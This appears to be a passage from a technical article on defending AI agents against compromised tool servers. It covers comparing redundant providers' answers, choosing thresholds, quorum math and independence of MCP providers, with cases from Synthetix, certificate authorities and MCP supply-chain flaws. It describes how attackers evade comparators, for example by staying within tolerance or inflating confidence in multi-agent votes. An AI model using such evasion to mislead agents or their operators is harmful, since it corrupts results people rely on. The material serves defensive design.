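| Search results | Shared items divided by all distinct items | A bad link among the items that only one provider returned |
| Random output | Statistical test over many samples | A false answer to a question outside the test |

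A hash function turns a file into a short string that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Comparing hashes works well for a software package or a published document, but poorly for a page that prints the current time. *Anomaly Detection with Diagnosis in Diversified Systems using Information Flow Graphs* (Majorczyk, Totel and colleagues, 2008) describes two early systems that compared web servers. DIT compared hashes of the pages, while HACQIT compared only status codes, the numbers web servers use to report success or failure. Comparing status codes would miss a false price, because it normally arrives with the same success code as a true one.

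A simple way to compare two numbers is to divide their difference by the larger one. Suppose three servers return euro-dollar rates of 1.0842, 1.0845 and 1.1390, and the tolerance is 0.1%. The two lower rates differ by about 0.03%, so they agree. The third differs from both by about 4.8%, nearly 50 times the tolerance. The comparator can flag it with confidence, although the server may only have returned the rate for a different day. The voting rule determines how many answers must match before the system releases a result.

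The tolerance also sets how large an error an attacker can introduce without being detected. If the third server had returned 1.0852, all three rates would have counted as agreeing. Converting €1 million at that rate instead of 1.0842 gives $1,000 more.

Search results need a much looser standard than exchange rates. The usual measure divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either, written |A∩B|/|A∪B|. If two lists of ten links share four, there are 16 distinct links and the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Two honest search engines could easily score this low, because each has its own index and ranking method.

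Low normal overlap makes tampering hard to detect. If a compromised server replaces one of its six unshared links with a malicious page, the overlap stays at 0.25. If it replaces a shared link instead, the overlap falls to 3/17, or about 0.18, which may still be normal for this pair. The measure also ignores order, so a server can move a harmful link to the top without affecting the score. A stricter comparator could release only the four shared links but would discard the other 12, most of which may be useful.

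Lists that are supposed to be complete are easier to check. For example, two monitoring servers that watch the same machine should return the same alerts, giving an overlap of 1.

### Outputs that differ every time

Some tools give a different answer each time even when nothing is wrong. A language model, for example, usually picks its words partly at random, so two honest hosts of the same model will return different text for the same prompt. Comparing one reply with another shows very little about whether either host is compromised.

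Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many replies at once. Their test asks whether a host's outputs come from the same distribution as those of a reference copy of the model. In the main experiments they used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. They scored the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculated:

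distance = average similarity within the host's replies + average similarity within the reference replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sources run the same model, a reply from the host resembles a reference reply as closely as it resembles another reply from the host, and the distance between the two sets is close to zero. Chance alone will produce some distance, which one can estimate by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, this suggests that the models differ.

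In simulations with known changes to the model, such as compression or an added watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected every substitution of an entirely different model except swaps between close relatives in the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of one company's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, another developer's model. These differences don't point to an attack, because hosts often compress models to save money. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would alter the output. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every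 test, and the paper declares this as a conflict of interest.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. At one of them, the models offered as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave significantly different outputs from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. A separate fingerprinting method supported this result. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the samples used.

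A compromised server that returns false answers only to questions the attacker has chosen will pass any test made up of other questions. Model equality testing is therefore useful for checking a provider from time to time, but the comparator cannot use it to decide whether to release a particular answer.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much honest providers normally differ, which the operator has to measure. The operator can send ordinary requests to all the providers for a week or more, score every comparison, and choose a threshold that nearly all the scores meet. The threshold then needs to be tested on fresh traffic, because any threshold will fit the data used to choose it. Setting a target such as 99.9% agreement takes far more than 1,000 requests, since with 1,000 a single odd reply would decide the result.

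The sample should include periods when honest providers are likely to disagree more. For example, exchange rates from two honest providers may stay within 0.1% of each other on a quiet day but drift further apart when the market moves fast. *DiveInto* describes a tool for finding incompatibilities between different server programs before they are used together. The tool examines recorded network traffic for replies that differ in format or meaning, including differences caused by programs that do not behave identically on every run.

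Like "trust on first use", this method also requires the providers to be honest at the start, while the operator collects the sample. If one of them is already returning false answers, its errors will count as normal variation and make the threshold too loose.

No trial on agent tools has been published, so the closest evidence on false alarms comes from web servers. *COTS diversity based intrusion detection and application to web servers* (2006) describes a system, presented by Totel, Majorczyk and Mé in 2005, that detects break-ins by comparing the replies of different server programs. The team used existing programs ("commercial off-the-shelf", or COTS) instead of writing several versions of its own. The system sent each request to Apache on Mac OS X, IIS on Windows 2000 and thttpd on Linux. An attack that works on one should fail on the others, so the compromised server's reply should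 differ from the other two.

The team found that this kind of comparison can produce many false alarms, because honest programs handle some requests differently. The team added masking rules that describe the known harmless differences, which is much easier than describing all correct web server behavior. A comparator for agent tools could use similar rules, but an attacker could exploit each one. If the comparator ignores a field because honest providers fill it in differently, it will miss a false value there.

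The detailed false-alarm figures come from the 2008 follow-up. An attacker who controls a server can send the same reply as the uncompromised servers while doing damage inside the machine, so Majorczyk and colleagues compared the files, processes and network connections that each server used while handling a request. The user of a remote tool server cannot see these, so the figures are only a rough guide to the false alarms that comparing replies would produce.

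The paper sets the threshold at 0.7, on a scale where a higher score means more similar behaviour, based on a week of traffic (71,596 requests) from its authors' campus website. More than 99.5% of these requests passed. In another week of 105,228 requests, the system raised 140 alarms (0.13% of requests), or 20 a day, all of them false. The paper calls this rate acceptable in its results and too high in its conclusion.

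The system also tried to name the server at fault. In 120 of the 140 false alarms, it blamed the same honest server. In 18 others, two servers' answers differed from each other, but both were close enough to the third server's answer to count as agreeing with it, so the system could not name one. The same thing can happen with numbers. Under a 0.1% tolerance, a rate of 1.0849 agrees with both 1.0840 and 1.0858, but those two disagree with each other.

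A threshold that suits one service may fail on another. Majorczyk and colleagues also tested a website with a database, where normal requests had an average similarity of about 0.95. They raised the threshold to 0.8 and detected three of the four kinds of attack they had planted. Based on their scores, the threshold of 0.7 from the campus site would have detected only one.

### Why most alarms will be false

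Even when honest providers rarely disagree, their disagreements can hide a real attack among false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, a compromised server returns a false answer to one of them, and honest providers disagree 1% of the time. The comparator will raise about 100 false alarms. If it also catches the false answer, only about one alarm in 101 is real.

In general, if a fraction *p* of calls are attacks, the comparator catches a share *d* of them, and a share *f* of honest calls cause an alarm, then:

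share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f* and much less on the share of attacks caught. At the campus website's rate of 0.13%, the same 10,000 calls would produce about 13 false alarms, and one alarm in 14 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, honest providers could disagree only about once in 10,000 calls. The attack rate here is illustrative, because nobody knows how often tool servers deliberately return false answers.

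False alarms also interrupt work. If an agent makes 20 calls to finish a task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of tasks with no compromised server will trigger at least one. With a 0.13% chance per call, under 3% will. A comparator that stops the agent at every mismatch may therefore be tolerable for a bank transfer but too disruptive for routine searches.

### Release, hold or escalate

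If the scores are within the threshold, the comparator releases the agreed value. If they are not, a sensible first step for a read call (one that only returns information) is to wait briefly and query all the providers again. A difference caused by timing will usually disappear, but a server that keeps returning the false value will still disagree with the others. The comparator should log the original mismatch even if the second round agrees, because a compromised server may return one false answer and then behave normally.

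If the mismatch remains, the comparator should withhold the disputed values and report to the model that the call failed, because agents in the AgentAbstain tests handled explicit failures better than conflicting results. Passing on both values with a warning label would do little to stop the model from using the false one.

Escalation can mean asking another provider, alerting a person or applying stricter rules to later calls. *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server* describes an early system that could apply stricter rules. When monitors reported trouble in a group of different web servers, the system could require stricter agreement between the servers' replies, which lowered capacity. It could also block suspicious clients or restart a server that appeared corrupt.

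An agent's comparator could likewise require more matching answers after the same provider is involved in several unexplained mismatches. It should not drop that provider automatically, because repeated disagreement may only mean that the provider works differently from the others, as with the honest web server that was blamed 120 times in a week.

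## How many providers are needed and how they vote

When two providers disagree, the comparator can withhold both answers, but it cannot identify the false one. A third provider may make that possible. How many providers an operator needs depends on whether the comparator only has to detect a false answer (detection), still has to return the correct one (masking), or also has to identify the server at fault (attribution).

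The usual calculation of how many providers are needed assumes that an attacker controls at most *f* of them and can make those return anything, including the same false answer. It also assumes that honest providers' answers agree once the comparator has converted them to canonical form and applied its tolerance.

### Counting the answers

If at most *f* providers are compromised and *f* + 1 return the same answer, at least one of them is honest, so the answer must be right. With *f* = 1, this takes two providers. If both return a euro-dollar rate of 1.0842, the agent can use it. If one returns 1.0842 and the other 1.1390, the comparator has detected a problem but can't tell which rate is right, so it releases neither. A compromised server can therefore stop the agent's work by disagreeing on every call.

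Masking *f* compromised providers takes 2*f* + 1 answers. At least *f* + 1 of them come from honest providers and match, while a false value can get at most *f* votes, so only the right answer can reach *f* + 1. With *f* = 1, three providers might return 1.0842, 1.0845 and 1.1390. The first two agree within the 0.1% tolerance and outvote the third. The comparator can query two providers first and the third only if they disagree.

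A vote works only if enough answers arrive. Suppose one of three servers returns a false value while an honest one is slow. The comparator has two conflicting replies, 1.0842 and 1.1390, and has to wait for the third. With a fourth provider, it would have three replies, two of them honest, and could decide at once. In general, if up to *f* providers may be compromised, 3*f* + 1 providers let the comparator decide after 2*f* + 1 replies. Even if the *f* silent providers are all honest and *f* of the replies are false, the other *f* + 1 replies match.

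| Goal | Providers | With *f* = 1 | With *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a false answer | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return the right answer once every honest provider has replied | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Return the right answer without waiting for *f* silent providers | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

A fourth provider helps only when one honest server is slow while another returns a false answer. With three providers, if the compromised server is the one that does not respond, the other two match and the comparator can release their answer. To tolerate *f* providers that return false answers and *s* honest providers that do not respond, an operator needs 2*f* + *s* + 1 providers. For example, tolerating one false answer and two simultaneous outages requires five providers.

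The quorum, the number of matching answers required, is *f* + 1 in every row of the table, so an attacker has to control *f* + 1 servers. With the quorum fixed, extra providers make it more likely that enough honest answers arrive, but they also make it slightly easier for an attacker to reach the quorum. Suppose each provider has an independent 1% chance of being compromised and all compromised servers return the same false value. The chance that both of two providers are compromised is 0.01%. With three providers and a quorum of two, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03%, because the attacker can succeed with any of three pairs. Requiring three matches out of five lowers it to about 0.001%. The 1% is only an illustration, and providers that share a weakness may be compromised together much more often.

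### Data that agents also write

These counts fail if honest servers can hold different data, which happens when agents write to the servers as well as read from them. Suppose several agents keep shared notes on three storage servers, A, B and C. To tolerate one server that doesn't respond, the system treats a note as saved once two servers have it. One agent changes a delivery address, and the change reaches A and B. Another agent then reads from B and C. C is honest but never received the change, while B is compromised and returns the old address. The two replies match, so the second agent accepts the old address.

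To prevent this, every group of servers that answers a read has to share enough servers with every group that stored a write. With *n* servers and groups of *q*, any two groups share at least 2*q* − *n* servers. With four servers and groups of three, they share at least two, and at most one of those is compromised, so every read reaches an honest server that has the latest note. One honest server is enough if agents number and sign their notes, because the reader can take the newest note with a valid signature and a compromised server cannot forge the signature.

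The general requirement is 3*f* + 1 servers. Castro and Liskov's 1999 protocol, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, needs the same number for servers that must agree on the order of their clients' requests. ("Byzantine" is the standard term for a component that may behave in any way at all, including maliciously.)

If the notes carry no signatures, one honest copy is not enough, because the reader cannot distinguish it from a forgery. For this case, Malkhi and Reiter's work on Byzantine quorum systems uses 4*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* compromised ones. With *f* = 1, each read or write uses four of the five servers, so any two of these groups share at least three. At least two of the shared servers are honest and return the latest note, while the compromised server cannot produce two matching copies of a false one. An agent that only looks up prices or documents doesn't need these larger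 quorums, since it never changes what the servers hold.

### Majorities and medians

A majority vote suits answers that should match exactly, such as a file's hash. Exchange rates from honest providers often differ slightly, so the comparator still has to choose which number to release after a successful vote. If two honest providers report 1.0842 and 1.0845 and a compromised one reports 1.1390, the average is 1.1026, which is higher than either honest rate. A higher false rate would raise the average further.

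The median, or middle value, is 1.0845. With 2*f* + 1 answers, it always lies within the range of the honest ones. For the median to be higher than every honest answer, all *f* + 1 honest answers would have to be below it, but there are only *f* places below the middle. For the same reason, it cannot be lower than every honest answer.

An attacker who controls the third server can therefore move the released rate only between 1.0842 and 1.0845, a difference of $300 on €1 million. The median also reduces what an attacker can gain by staying within the tolerance. A false rate of 1.0852 would count as agreeing with the other two, but the comparator would still release 1.0845.

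The median always produces a number, even when the providers' answers are far apart. Rates of 1.0842, 1.0900 and 1.1390 have a median of 1.0900, although no two of them agree. The comparator should therefore check that enough answers match before taking the median. With two answers, the median is the same as the average and gives no protection.

When providers return lists, the comparator can count votes for each item separately. If three monitoring servers are expected to report the same alerts, the comparator can keep every alert that at least two of them list. A single compromised server then cannot hide an alert that both honest servers report, or add one that neither reports. This rule suits complete lists like these better than web search results.

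### Votes that models count or weight

Ordinary code can do all this counting. Several agents could instead query one provider each and discuss the results until they agree, but language models do not reliably reach agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number between 0 and 50. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds and succeeded if they all settled on one of the starting numbers.

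Groups of LLM agents agreed on a valid number in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no attacker present. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Adding malicious agents lowered the success rate, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They still rarely agreed on an invalid number. Both models tested were small, and the larger one did much better (67.4% against 15.8%), so a stronger model might solve the problem. However, there is little reason for providers to discuss their tool results before those results are compared, because they don't have to persuade one another.

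Giving more weight to answers with high confidence scores is also risky, because a compromised server can report any score. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method that relies on such scores. Each group had seven agents, including one adversary that always reported full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, when every agent could read all the others' replies, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% after it. Accuracy stayed at 69.5% with the paper's own method, in which each agent scores the replies it receives and discards some of the lowest.

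The test had only thirty questions, but the weakness doesn't depend on the exact figures. The receiver's own scores are limited too, because they help only if the receiver can recognise a wrong answer. For example, a model has little basis for judging whether yesterday's exchange rate was 1.0842 or 1.0942. Giving each provider one equal vote avoids both problems.

### Naming the server at fault

A provider that loses a vote becomes a suspect. One lost vote is weak evidence of compromise, since honest servers also disagree, but repeated losses can add up to strong evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence from each vote.

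Suppose the operator starts by assuming a 1% chance that server C is compromised, which is odds of 1 to 99. Past measurements show that an honest server is the only one to disagree on 1% of calls, and the operator guesses that a compromised one would be on 20%. Each such disagreement is 20 times as likely from a compromised server, so it multiplies the odds by 20. Each agreement multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. After one call on which C disagrees, the odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If C has disagreed on three of 11 calls, the probability is about 94%.

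The result depends heavily on how often C disagrees when honest. If that happens on 10% of calls instead of 1%, a disagreement only doubles the odds, and the same record leaves the probability at about 3%. The operator therefore has to measure this rate for each provider and each kind of request. The system of Majorczyk and colleagues repeatedly flagged an honest web server, and an operator using one rate for all providers would have concluded that the server was compromised.

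The calculation also assumes that each call is separate evidence. If C disagrees three times about the same share because it uses the price from another stock exchange, all three disagreements have the same cause, and counting them separately would make C look far more suspicious than it should.

A clean record proves little, because the calculation assumes that a compromised server returns false results on a fifth of calls. A server that falsifies only one company's share price would look increasingly trustworthy until someone asked about that company. Having two of the three servers compromised is a worse problem, because they can outvote the third every time, and the evidence will steadily build up against the uncompromised server.

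An operator's record of disagreements, even if correct, may not convince anyone else, because the operator could have invented it. Saving the encrypted traffic doesn't help, because both ends of an ordinary secure web connection share the keys that protect the data, so the client could have produced the same record alone. A digital signature solves this because the server signs its reply with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check where the reply came from. The signature should cover the request as well as the reply, so that the server cannot later claim to have answered a different question. It should also cover a random number chosen by the client, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as new.

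Roughtime, a protocol for getting the time from servers that the client does not fully trust, links the servers' replies. The client sends a random number to the first server, which signs it together with the current time. The client then hashes this reply with fresh random data and sends the hash to a second server, which signs it with its own time. Because the second reply depends on the first, it must have come later. If the first server gave the time as 12:05 and the second as 12:00, and each claimed to be accurate to within a few seconds, the two signed replies prove to any third party that at least one server was wrong. Finding out which one requires more servers or another clock.

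Signed exchange rates would work similarly. If two providers signed different closing rates for October 6, such as 1.0842 and 1.1390, the signed rates would prove that the providers had contradicted each other, and someone could later check both against an official rate for that day. If the same server had signed both, the two signed rates alone would show that it had contradicted itself. Signatures cannot prevent a server from reporting a false rate, though, because an attacker who controls the server can usually sign with its key.

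### When providers do not answer

A third provider does not help if the comparator accepts the majority of the replies it receives. An attacker who controls one of the three can flood the other two with traffic until they time out. The false answer is then the only reply, so the comparator accepts it. If the quorum stays at two regardless of how many providers reply, the comparator releases no answer in this case.

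An outage can remove the protection without an attack, as happened in June 2019 at Synthetix, a platform for trading tokens that follow the prices of currencies and commodities. Its oracle, the component that combined prices from several commercial services, normally discarded outliers. According to Synthetix's post-mortem, an earlier, unrelated outage had left only two services supplying the price of the Korean won, and the company's error reporting had not caught it. One of the two then began intermittently reporting a price 1,000 times too high. Because the oracle had only two prices, it averaged them.

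The average of a correct price and one 1,000 times as high is about 500 times too high. A trading bot detected the error and traded in and out of the won token, making over $1 billion in paper profit in less than an hour. Users raised the alarm, and the company's chief technology officer stopped the price feed, which halted all trading. In a statement that CoinDesk (2019) reported, the company said that the bot's owner had agreed to reverse the trades in exchange for a bug bounty and that no funds were lost.

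Nobody had compromised the faulty service, but a malicious price would have had the same effect. The oracle used a sound rule for three or more prices but silently switched to an unsafe one when it had only two. If it had always required at least two matching prices, it would have produced no price for the won, and trading in that currency would have stopped. That is a much smaller problem than selling it at the wrong price. The comparator should also raise an alarm as soon as it loses a provider, before a second fault can lead to a wrong result.

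*SIP-65*, a later Synthetix proposal, adds a check that compares each price with the price at the last trade. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system suspends the token until people have investigated. The proposal also cites a second failure, in February 2020, when silver was mispriced as gold. That error came through Chainlink, the price network Synthetix had planned to use to make its oracle more robust after the first failure. This check needs no second provider, so it can catch a sudden jump that every provider reports. It would miss a false price close to the last one, and it would also halt trading after a real crash.

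With a fixed quorum, the comparator sometimes cannot return a result. If each provider independently answers 90% of requests, two providers that must match will produce a result for 81% of them. Adding a third provider while keeping the quorum at two raises this to 97%. The gain will usually be smaller in practice because outages and gaps in coverage often coincide.

Unlike a missing reply, a reply that no record exists can count as a vote. The comparator should count it if the provider normally covers that kind of question. If the provider often lacks such records, the comparator should treat the reply as an abstention and leave the quorum unchanged.

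### The quorum that certificate authorities use

Certificate authorities already apply a fixed quorum on the public Internet. They issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to place a random token on the site and then fetching it. An attacker can defeat this check by diverting the authority's traffic and answering in the site's place. Such diversions abuse the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routing information. Because a diversion may affect only part of the Internet, the authority repeats the check from distant vantage points.

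The non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt adopted this practice voluntarily at first. In its *multi perspective validation* (2020), the check had to succeed from its own data centre and from at least two of three remote points, so an attacker had to take over three network paths at once. Let's Encrypt later moved to four remote points. A ballot of the CA/Browser Forum (2024), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made the practice compulsory.

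The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* raise the minimum in stages. The last column of the table is the number of remote checks that must match the authority's primary check, plus one for the primary check itself.

| In force from | Minimum remote points | Remote failures allowed | Matching checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| March 15, 2026 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
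| June 15, 2026 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| December 15, 2026 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The minimum is therefore four remote points for the first half of December 2026 and five from December 15. The CA/Browser Forum's *TBR SC104* (2026), a later version of the text, keeps the same schedule. Let's Encrypt (2026) announced in October that it was adding two remote points, partly to meet the new minimum. If it still had four, it will now have six. An authority with six or more may accept two failures, so Let's Encrypt would still need five matching checks but could tolerate one more outage.

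Requiring five matching checks prevents an attacker who controls four paths from obtaining a false certificate, which is the *f* + 1 rule with *f* = 4. The authority must refuse the certificate if the primary check or two of the five remote checks fail. An outage can therefore force an honest applicant to try again, but issuing a certificate to the wrong person would be worse because that person could impersonate the website.

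A remote point that times out has not seen the token, so it counts as a failure, and the required quorum stays the same. The rules are looser for a second check, in which the authority looks up whether the domain's owner has restricted who may issue certificates for it. A failed lookup in this check can count as permission under certain conditions, including at least one retry. Authorities may repeat the whole procedure any number of times, but they must not carry over successes from an earlier attempt. A comparator that queries its providers again after a mismatch should follow the same rule, because pooling the rounds could let one server vote twice.

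The rules are also meant to stop one diversion from fooling several vantage points. Any two points must be at least 500 km apart, and they may not share cached results, since an attacker could poison a shared cache through one point and mislead the others. The remote points that confirm the result must also fall within the regions of at least two Regional Internet Registries, which allocate Internet addresses in different parts of the world. This last requirement is not entirely clear. In *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, a mailing-list discussion, one participant recalled that the aim was to require addresses from different registries, but did not know whether a cloud company that gets all its addresses from one registry would be just as safe.

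All these vantage points also report to the same certificate authority. They protect it against an attacker who controls part of the network, but not against one who takes over the authority's own systems.

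## What makes two providers independent

The vote counts above apply only if an attacker who takes over one provider gains no control over the others. This condition can fail even when the providers have different names and owners. If two of three providers depend on the same component, an attacker who corrupts it can make both return the same false answer and outvote the third.

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) presents MCPacific, a map that sorts MCP tools by what they do. One of its categories contains 18 tools from different servers that send an email through Gmail. Their maintainers include both companies and individuals. The tools are written in several languages, including Python, Go and C#, and were last updated between 15 and 480 days before the study. Yet all 18 pass the message to the same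 Google service, so they share an upstream source, the service or data set behind a tool's answer.

Two providers can therefore be independent in one layer and not in another, and a buyer has to check each layer separately.

| Layer | Evidence a buyer can obtain | Attack that defeats both providers if they share the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and publishing account | Company records, contracts, account names on package registries | Buying the company or stealing the account |
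| Source code | Public repositories, fork history, a comparison of the code | Malicious code that a copy inherits, or one exploit that works on both |
| Libraries and protocol kits | Lock files and lists of components | A hijacked release of a common package |
| Host and network | Address records, lists of subcontractors | A stolen administrator credential at the host |
| Upstream source | Documentation, contracts, errors that both providers repeat | False data at the source |

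### Owner and publishing account

A buyer of a commercial service can find out who owns the company that signs the contract. For a published package, the registry shows which account released it, and two packages from the same account count as one provider even if their names differ.

Common ownership is easy to overlook because a few developers publish a large share of the tools. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang et al., 2026) collected 7,508 MCP code repositories from three marketplaces and extracted 87,564 tools. The ten developers with the most tools owned 2.6% of the repositories but 27.6% of the tools. Two tools from a marketplace search are therefore more likely to have the same author than the number of repositories suggests.

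An attacker who steals a publishing account can release malicious versions of all its packages at once. Two providers with different account names can still share this risk, since one person can open two accounts. Ownership can also change after the buyer has checked it, as when the maintainer of event-stream gave the package to a stranger. A buyer with a contract can ask for notice of any sale, while a user of free packages can only watch for a new publisher.

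### Source code

Separate owners may run copies of the same program. If the original contained hidden malicious code, the copies may contain it too. An ordinary flaw can be just as useful to an attacker, who can break into one copy and then use the same method on the others.

Kim and colleagues compared the code of repositories by different developers in two ways. First, they calculated Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure described earlier for search results, using the distinct tokens in each repository's code. Second, they used ssdeep, which hashes the code in pieces and so can detect long copied passages even if someone has edited the code around them. Unrelated projects can score highly because they use the same framework, so the team also read 20 pairs from each range of scores. They counted a pair as clones only if the code implementing their core functionality matched.

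| Measure | Pairs scoring at least 80 out of 100 | Repositories in those pairs | Clones among 20 sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 758 | 441 | 12 (60%) |
| ssdeep | 517 | 391 | 17 (85%) |

The 60% and 85% apply only to the most similar pairs, which involve 5.9% and 5.2% of the repositories, and some of those pairs are not clones. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of 39% to 78% for Jaccard and 64% to 95% for ssdeep.

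Less similar pairs can be clones too. Five of the 20 sampled pairs with Jaccard scores between 40 and 60 were clones. At that rate, about 27,000 of the 107,481 pairs in this range would be clones, far more than in the top range. These pairs may come from relatively few repositories, because 230 repositories built from one template would form over 26,000 pairs. The share of MCP servers with copied code could still be well above 6%, but the study doesn't establish a figure.

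By contrast, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no near-duplicate tools across different servers in a random sample from the official MCP registry. Afsar drew 400 npm packages that run on the user's machine, got 195 of them to start, and compared the wording of the names and descriptions of their 2,766 tools. About 2.8% of the tools had a close match, always within the same server, where one developer had written families of similar tools.

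These results are compatible, partly because Afsar compared descriptions and Kim's team compared code. A developer can copy a server and rewrite its descriptions, and Afsar acknowledges that the method would miss this. Afsar's sample was also small. The clone study found 758 very similar pairs among about 29 million, or one in 38,500. Afsar's 195 servers form only 18,915 pairs, which at the same rate would include about half a very similar pair, so finding none is weak evidence against copying. If clones with lower scores are as common as the small samples suggest, Afsar's servers should include about 20 cloned pairs. Finding none would then mean that either the copiers rewrote their descriptions or the registry contains fewer copies than the marketplaces.

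MCPacific, by Tang and colleagues, compared tools that do the same job and use the same programming language but come from different repositories. Their entry functions had the same number of lines in only about 9% of pairs. Since an unedited copy would have the same length, most alternatives are not exact copies, though some may be edited copies.

A buyer should not take different descriptions as evidence of different code. If both repositories are public, the buyer can check whether one is a fork of the other, run a similarity tool, and read the parts that build requests, parse responses and handle logins. Matching setup files and framework code are weak evidence of copying. With a closed remote server, the buyer can only ask the provider or send both servers unusual inputs and see whether they fail in the same way.

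Two providers may also run the same package because their coding agents chose it. Help Net Security describes a study of sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of those sessions, the package name appears to have come from the model's training data. Separately written code can also share a mistake. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a recent example.

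### Libraries and protocol kits

Two servers whose own code has nothing in common may still load many of the same packages. Help Net Security reports that the "pinned" server in Corelight's lab had 69 packages, and that 23 of them changed version in five weeks, including a cryptography library and the MCP kit. If an attacker hijacks a popular package, every provider that installs the new release gets the malicious code. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm compromised MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

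The most useful evidence is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a server should install. A buyer can compare two providers' lock files to see which packages they share, but this comparison is reliable only if both providers install from their lock files. In the Corelight case, the launcher skipped the project's lock file and fetched packages afresh. Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended setup for 23 of them pulled packages from a public registry at every launch, installation or build.

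Providers can rarely avoid using the same packages, but they can update them at different times. Corelight froze five servers using lock files and started them 457 times over two weeks, and their package lists never changed. A provider that does this would not install a hijacked release that is live for only a few hours, even if the other provider did. The drawback is that frozen servers run older code. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already behind the versions available that day, and some of those mattered for security. An attacker could exploit an old flaw in the frozen server but would need another method to compromise the updated one.

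The official MCP software development kits (SDKs) are an especially widespread dependency. In April 2026, Ox Security reported a weakness in them that let its researchers run commands on six live services. A client starts a local MCP server by running a command, then communicates with it through standard input and output (STDIO). The SDK runs whatever command the application supplies, even if it doesn't start an MCP server. If the application lets outsiders set the command, for example on a settings page, they can run anything on its machine. According to ITPro, the researchers first noticed this in a program called GPT Researcher and suspected a component from the software company LangChain, but traced the cause to the underlying MCP code.

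OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* puts the reach at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, and lists the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs among those affected. Anthropic called the behaviour expected. According to OX, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic said the design is a secure default and developers are responsible for checking the input. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters.

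Anthropic has a point, because software that launches local servers has to run commands. But some developers will forget a check that each must add separately, so Ox has a point too, and its researchers obtained at least ten high or critical vulnerability listings for separate products. The figure of 200,000 is an upper limit from a company that sells protection against the problem. A remote provider that uses the kit is not open to this attack if it never lets outsiders influence a launch command, so the buyer should ask each provider about that as well as which kit it uses.

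Choosing providers that use kits in different languages helps only partly. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns or protocol behaviour that several kits implement in the same way. Other flaws are specific to one kit. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five security advisories for the TypeScript kit from October 20, 2026, one of them for a flaw that can send one client's answers to another. Fixing three of the five requires developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version, so a current version number in a lock file does not prove that a provider has fixed those three.

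### Host and network

A hosting company can usually change the programs on its machines, so two providers that use the same host both depend on its security. This affects a growing number of tools. In Afsar's count of the official registry in August 2026, 12,004 servers were available only remotely and 10,530 only as packages to install. In July, the package-only servers had still outnumbered the remote-only ones.

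GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes how one mistake at a host exposed thousands of servers. The host, Smithery, is an MCP registry that also runs servers for their developers. Developers submit a code repository with a configuration file that names the folder to build from, but Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the repository. In June 2025, GitGuardian's researchers named the repository's parent folder and obtained files from the home directory of the account that built the servers.

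One file contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran the servers. Smithery used the token to store server images, but the token also let its holder run commands on the machines. The account listed 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. The researchers recorded incoming traffic on one of these, and it contained a client's key for the Brave search service.

An attacker could also have changed what the servers returned, making two search tools with different code and unrelated developers give the same false result. Smithery replaced the token the day after GitGuardian reported the flaw and completed the fix a day later. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

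A buyer can investigate a provider's hosting from outside by using the domain name system (DNS) to find the network address behind a server's hostname, then checking public records for the company that holds that address. Ox Security used hostnames in a similar way to locate servers, and found that nearly 16% of 5,095 hostnames led outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This method can miss a shared host, because many services sit behind a content delivery network, which hides the machine that runs the service, and because two small hosts may rent from the same cloud company. Some providers publish a list of the outside companies that handle their customers' data, which can reveal a common host.

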